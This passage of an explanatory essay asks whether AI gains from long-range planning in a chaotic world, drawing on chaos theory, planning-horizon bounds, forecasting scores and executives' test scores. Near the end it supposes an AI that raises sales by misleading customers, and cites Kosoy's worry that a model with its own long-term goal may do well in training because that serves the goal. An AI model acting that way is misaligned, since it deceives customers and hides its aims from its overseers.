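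The couple can still choose July over November, because averages often stay predictable when details don't. Heninger and Johnson make this point themselves. An insurer can't tell which houses will catch fire, but if each of 10,000 houses has a 1% chance of a fire this year, it can expect about 100 fires, give or take 10. With only 100 houses, it would expect one fire, give or take one.

This works only if the houses burn independently and the 1% stays the same. One wildfire could destroy a thousand of them, and a drier climate could change the rate. AI Impacts likewise cautions that some chaotic systems switch between different patterns of behaviour, which may make even their averages unpredictable.

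Slow processes also allow longer plans. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the starting state eventually stops mattering and only a fixed set of probabilities remains. Economic growth and technology have not settled down like this, and their trends last a long time. A planner could therefore start with the slowest processes and work back to the faster ones.

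Barak answered that the predictable part of the future is usually simple, so a simple rule captures it about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise in the long run. A council planning secondary schools for ten years from now can forecast demand by counting today's small children, which is useful but takes little intelligence. Complicated rules are also more fragile because their errors compound, as an agent's do over many steps. If a strategy depends on twenty independent facts, each 90% certain, the chance that all of them are correct is only 12%.

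Kosoy was not persuaded that the predictable part must be simple, and neither of them had measurements to settle the matter. AI Impacts takes a position between them. Finding the best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can be difficult, so the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall as the horizon grows. But the benefit of additional intelligence does fall, which narrows the gap between an AI executive and a human one without closing it.

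### Steering instead of predicting

A planner that can act again needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. Suppose a small deviation doubles every two days. Uncorrected, it grows about 33,000-fold in a month, but if an agent measures and corrects it every day, it grows by only 41% before the next correction.

One reader made this reply in a comment under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, arguing that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful actions can substitute for one another. The reader gave the example of plasma in a fusion machine, which fast controllers can hold in place even though it is highly chaotic. The comment also cites a 2021 economic model by Millner and Heyen in which long-range forecasts become less valuable as people gain more control over outcomes.

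Corrections require regular measurements and actions strong enough to make a difference. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. Some decisions can't be corrected. A company that sells its only factory can't undo the sale when demand recovers, so it has to think harder about the future before selling than before changing a price.

Good pinball players instead keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They don't need to know where the ball would go after 12 bounces, because they never let it bounce that often. AI Impacts describes this strategy in its article, and several readers thought it refuted the article's claim that nobody can perform consistently well without predicting what will happen.

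A business can similarly sign a fixed-price contract instead of forecasting the price of steel. Choosing which uncertainties to avoid takes some foresight, so a machine that was better at it could have a real advantage over people.

Frequent correction could let a machine do well in an unpredictable world, but it gives less support to Russell. The machine would succeed by reacting quickly, as the plasma controller at the Swiss tokamak does, rather than by looking further ahead.

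### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

Errors in the planner's own model, as well as the unpredictability of the world, can limit how far ahead it should plan. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves that an inaccurate model can make a shorter planning horizon better, even when computing time is unlimited.

They control the horizon through the discount factor γ, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 gives ten steps and 0.99 gives a hundred. The planner may use a shorter horizon than the one on which its results will count. Let T be the horizon that counts and H the one the planner uses. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, their bound on how much the planner loses, compared with the best possible policy, becomes

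loss ≤ (T − H) + 2H²ε.

The first part, the loss from ignoring the distant future, shrinks as H grows. The second, the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, grows with the square of H. ε falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is how many times the planner has observed the result of each action in each state. The bound holds with high probability.

Suppose T is 100 steps, and compare a planner that has ε = 0.0125 with one that has sixteen times as much data.

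| Planning horizon | Bound on the loss, less data | Bound on the loss, 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99 | 99 |
| 20 steps | 90 | 82.5 |
| 80 steps | 180 | 60 |
| 100 steps | 250 | 62.5 |

No planner can lose more than 100 here, so the bounds above 100 are uninformative. The best horizon by this measure is 1/(4ε), which is 20 steps for the first planner and 80 for the second. Sixteen times the data therefore makes the best horizon four times as long. The actual gain is somewhat smaller, because ε also rises a little as the horizon grows.

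The risk from an inaccurate model rises with the planning horizon because more policies can look like the best one. A planner that considers only the next reward will always choose the same actions, whatever its model predicts about later states. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look best over a long enough horizon, depending on the model. With so many candidates, the planner may choose one only because of errors in the model, which statisticians call overfitting.

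Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 small random problems in which rewards counted over about 100 steps. Planners learned their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning horizon grew with the amount of data but stayed at around two or three steps on average. However, an action's effects tend to fade quickly in random problems of this type, so planning further ahead could add little. In another test, planners had a perfect simulator but a limited number of simulated runs. A medium search depth worked best, and the best depth again increased with the number of runs.

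A planner can vary its horizon with the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and looks further ahead where the model is more accurate. It learned more efficiently than the systems it was compared with. A company could likewise plan its pension payments over decades and its advertising over months.

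Jiang and colleagues' work suggests why Russell's 2017 prediction depended on machines having more information as well as looking further ahead. But information about long strategies accumulates slowly, because it takes ten years to see how a ten-year strategy turns out.

### Small advantages in forecasting

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many real-world tasks have a high *irreducible error*, the part of the error that comes from chance and that no forecaster can remove. They thought people were already near this limit in areas such as predicting elections, and did not expect AI to do much better than trained people.

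A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance. A forecaster who says 40% can expect a score of 0.22, and one who says 50% can expect 0.25. Knowing the exact odds would therefore improve the 40% forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

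A difference that small can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market gives the event a 40% chance, so a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 60 cents. A forecaster who knows the true chance is 30% can expect 70 cents back, a profit of 17%. If she finds 100 separate opportunities like this and stakes a quarter of her money each time, she will typically end with almost nine times what she started with. Irreducible error therefore doesn't rule out a large advantage. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a company that claims to have multiplied its initial money 100,000-fold on the prediction market Kalshi.

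The advantage builds up because many questions are resolved quickly. On a question that stays open for fifteen years, the forecaster gets one bet instead of hundreds. This lends some support to Barak and Edelman's view that skill helps less over long horizons, though the reason is unrelated to chaos.

Long-range questions also make it hard to find out who forecasts well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example that nobody can check until 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to give the event a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5–10%. They may agree because they are all right, or because they used similar information and made the same mistake. Even the answer in 2040 will do little to show which forecaster is better. If the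 event doesn't happen, the two systems' squared errors will be 0.005 and 0.008.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting as already false or soon to be proven false. That may be right for questions that resolve within months, where AI systems can build a track record. Language models have not existed long enough to have a track record on ten-year questions.

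### Executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman look for evidence about long-range decisions by examining the people who make them. Swedish men used to take a cognitive test when they entered military service, and researchers have linked the scores to their later careers. Barak and Edelman take the following figures from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
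|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn about three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

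That expectation is too strong if the job also requires other qualities. AI Impacts suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would explain the data. Suppose companies choose executives from the top 0.1% of people, ranked by the sum of ten equally important, unrelated traits. Those executives would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, including intelligence.

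In a 2018 study of more than a million Swedish men, Renée Adams and colleagues found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% for cognitive ability, other personal qualities and height combined. But men in other managerial jobs who had a better combination outnumbered these chief executives by more than a hundred to one, so these traits can't be the main difference between chief executives and other managers.

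The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with company size. This fits Barak and Edelman's theory less well, because larger companies presumably need longer plans that involve more people. It is also unclear whether doctors, lawyers and economists always have the shorter horizons. A mathematician who commented on the essay cited Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which looked uncertain for years until Grigori Perelman completed it. The same reader said that many companies plan mainly for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election.

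The scores describe the people who get these jobs. They don't measure how much better a company would do under a more intelligent leader, and they cover only the human range. Similarly, a chess program's advantage over people would be hard to predict from the test scores of human grandmasters.

### Long-range strategy from short-range training

Barak and Edelman expect the most useful AI systems to learn from short-term objectives, partly because rewards at the end of long tasks provide little information for training. They argue that a system trained this way will pursue a long-term goal only if doing so correlates with success on the short-term one.

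Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text. If it wrote "blah" repeatedly, the next "blah" would soon be easy to predict, so a system maximizing its total score could make a few bad predictions at the start to get many good ones later. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

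Kosoy replied that selection for a short-term result can still produce a long-range planner by accident. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they ended up with many goals that have little to do with it. A system with its own long-term goal might also perform well during training because doing so serves that goal. Barak called it a very interesting technical question whether training on short tasks could produce a long-term planner.

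The network of Kobayashi and colleagues learned only to predict small actions, yet it came to represent experts' subgoals. This is some evidence about ability, though not about goals. The result fits Barak and Edelman's condition, because representing the subgoal helped with the prediction. But information about long plans helps with many short tasks. For example, a language model can better predict the next sentence of a company's history if it has learned the company's strategy.

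Another reader described how people might lengthen an AI's planning horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company rewards an AI for this month's sales, and the AI raises them by misleading customers. The obvious remedy is to judge it on sales and complaints over a year. Each such correction gives the AI a reason to plan further ahead.

If short-range tools acquire long-range abilities in either way, the two firms in Barak and Edelman's contest become harder to tell apart. In any case, AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a far more intelligent machine, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

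### What abstraction can do about it

Abstract actions help with unpredictability when the agent can correct errors along the way, as the traveller does on her walk to the station, or when the details cancel out. In a discussion of brain simulation, AI Impacts explains that a model can leave out small details only if their effects average out at the larger scale. If the system amplifies them instead, the simpler model will fail however well designed it is.

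A missed flight is an everyday case of amplification. Suppose a traveller's arrival time varies with a standard deviation of ten minutes. If she plans to arrive five minutes before the gate closes, she has a 31% chance of missing the flight, and a few red lights could delay her by a day. If she plans to arrive thirty minutes before, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The extra 25 minutes make "catch the flight" a reliable abstract action, even though the traffic is no more predictable.

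A planner can get this kind of reliability from spare time, savings, insurance or a refundable ticket. Each takes time or money, and a long plan may need many of them. If each year-long action in a plan has an 80% chance of turning out as expected, and the outcomes are independent, a plan of ten such actions has about an 11% chance of going entirely as expected. Describing the decade in ten actions instead of billions makes the plan easy to search but does not raise each action's 80% chance.

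The planner can still use the first year of such a plan and revise the rest. A long horizon is then useful mainly for choosing a first action that leaves good options open. A student who is unsure what work she will want in twenty years can study mathematics now, because it leads to many careers.

Such plans depend in large part on how people behave, which is only partly predictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale, from molecules to societies, and notes that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. For example, a particular commuter will probably be on her way to work at nine next Tuesday, though nobody can forecast what she will be thinking then.
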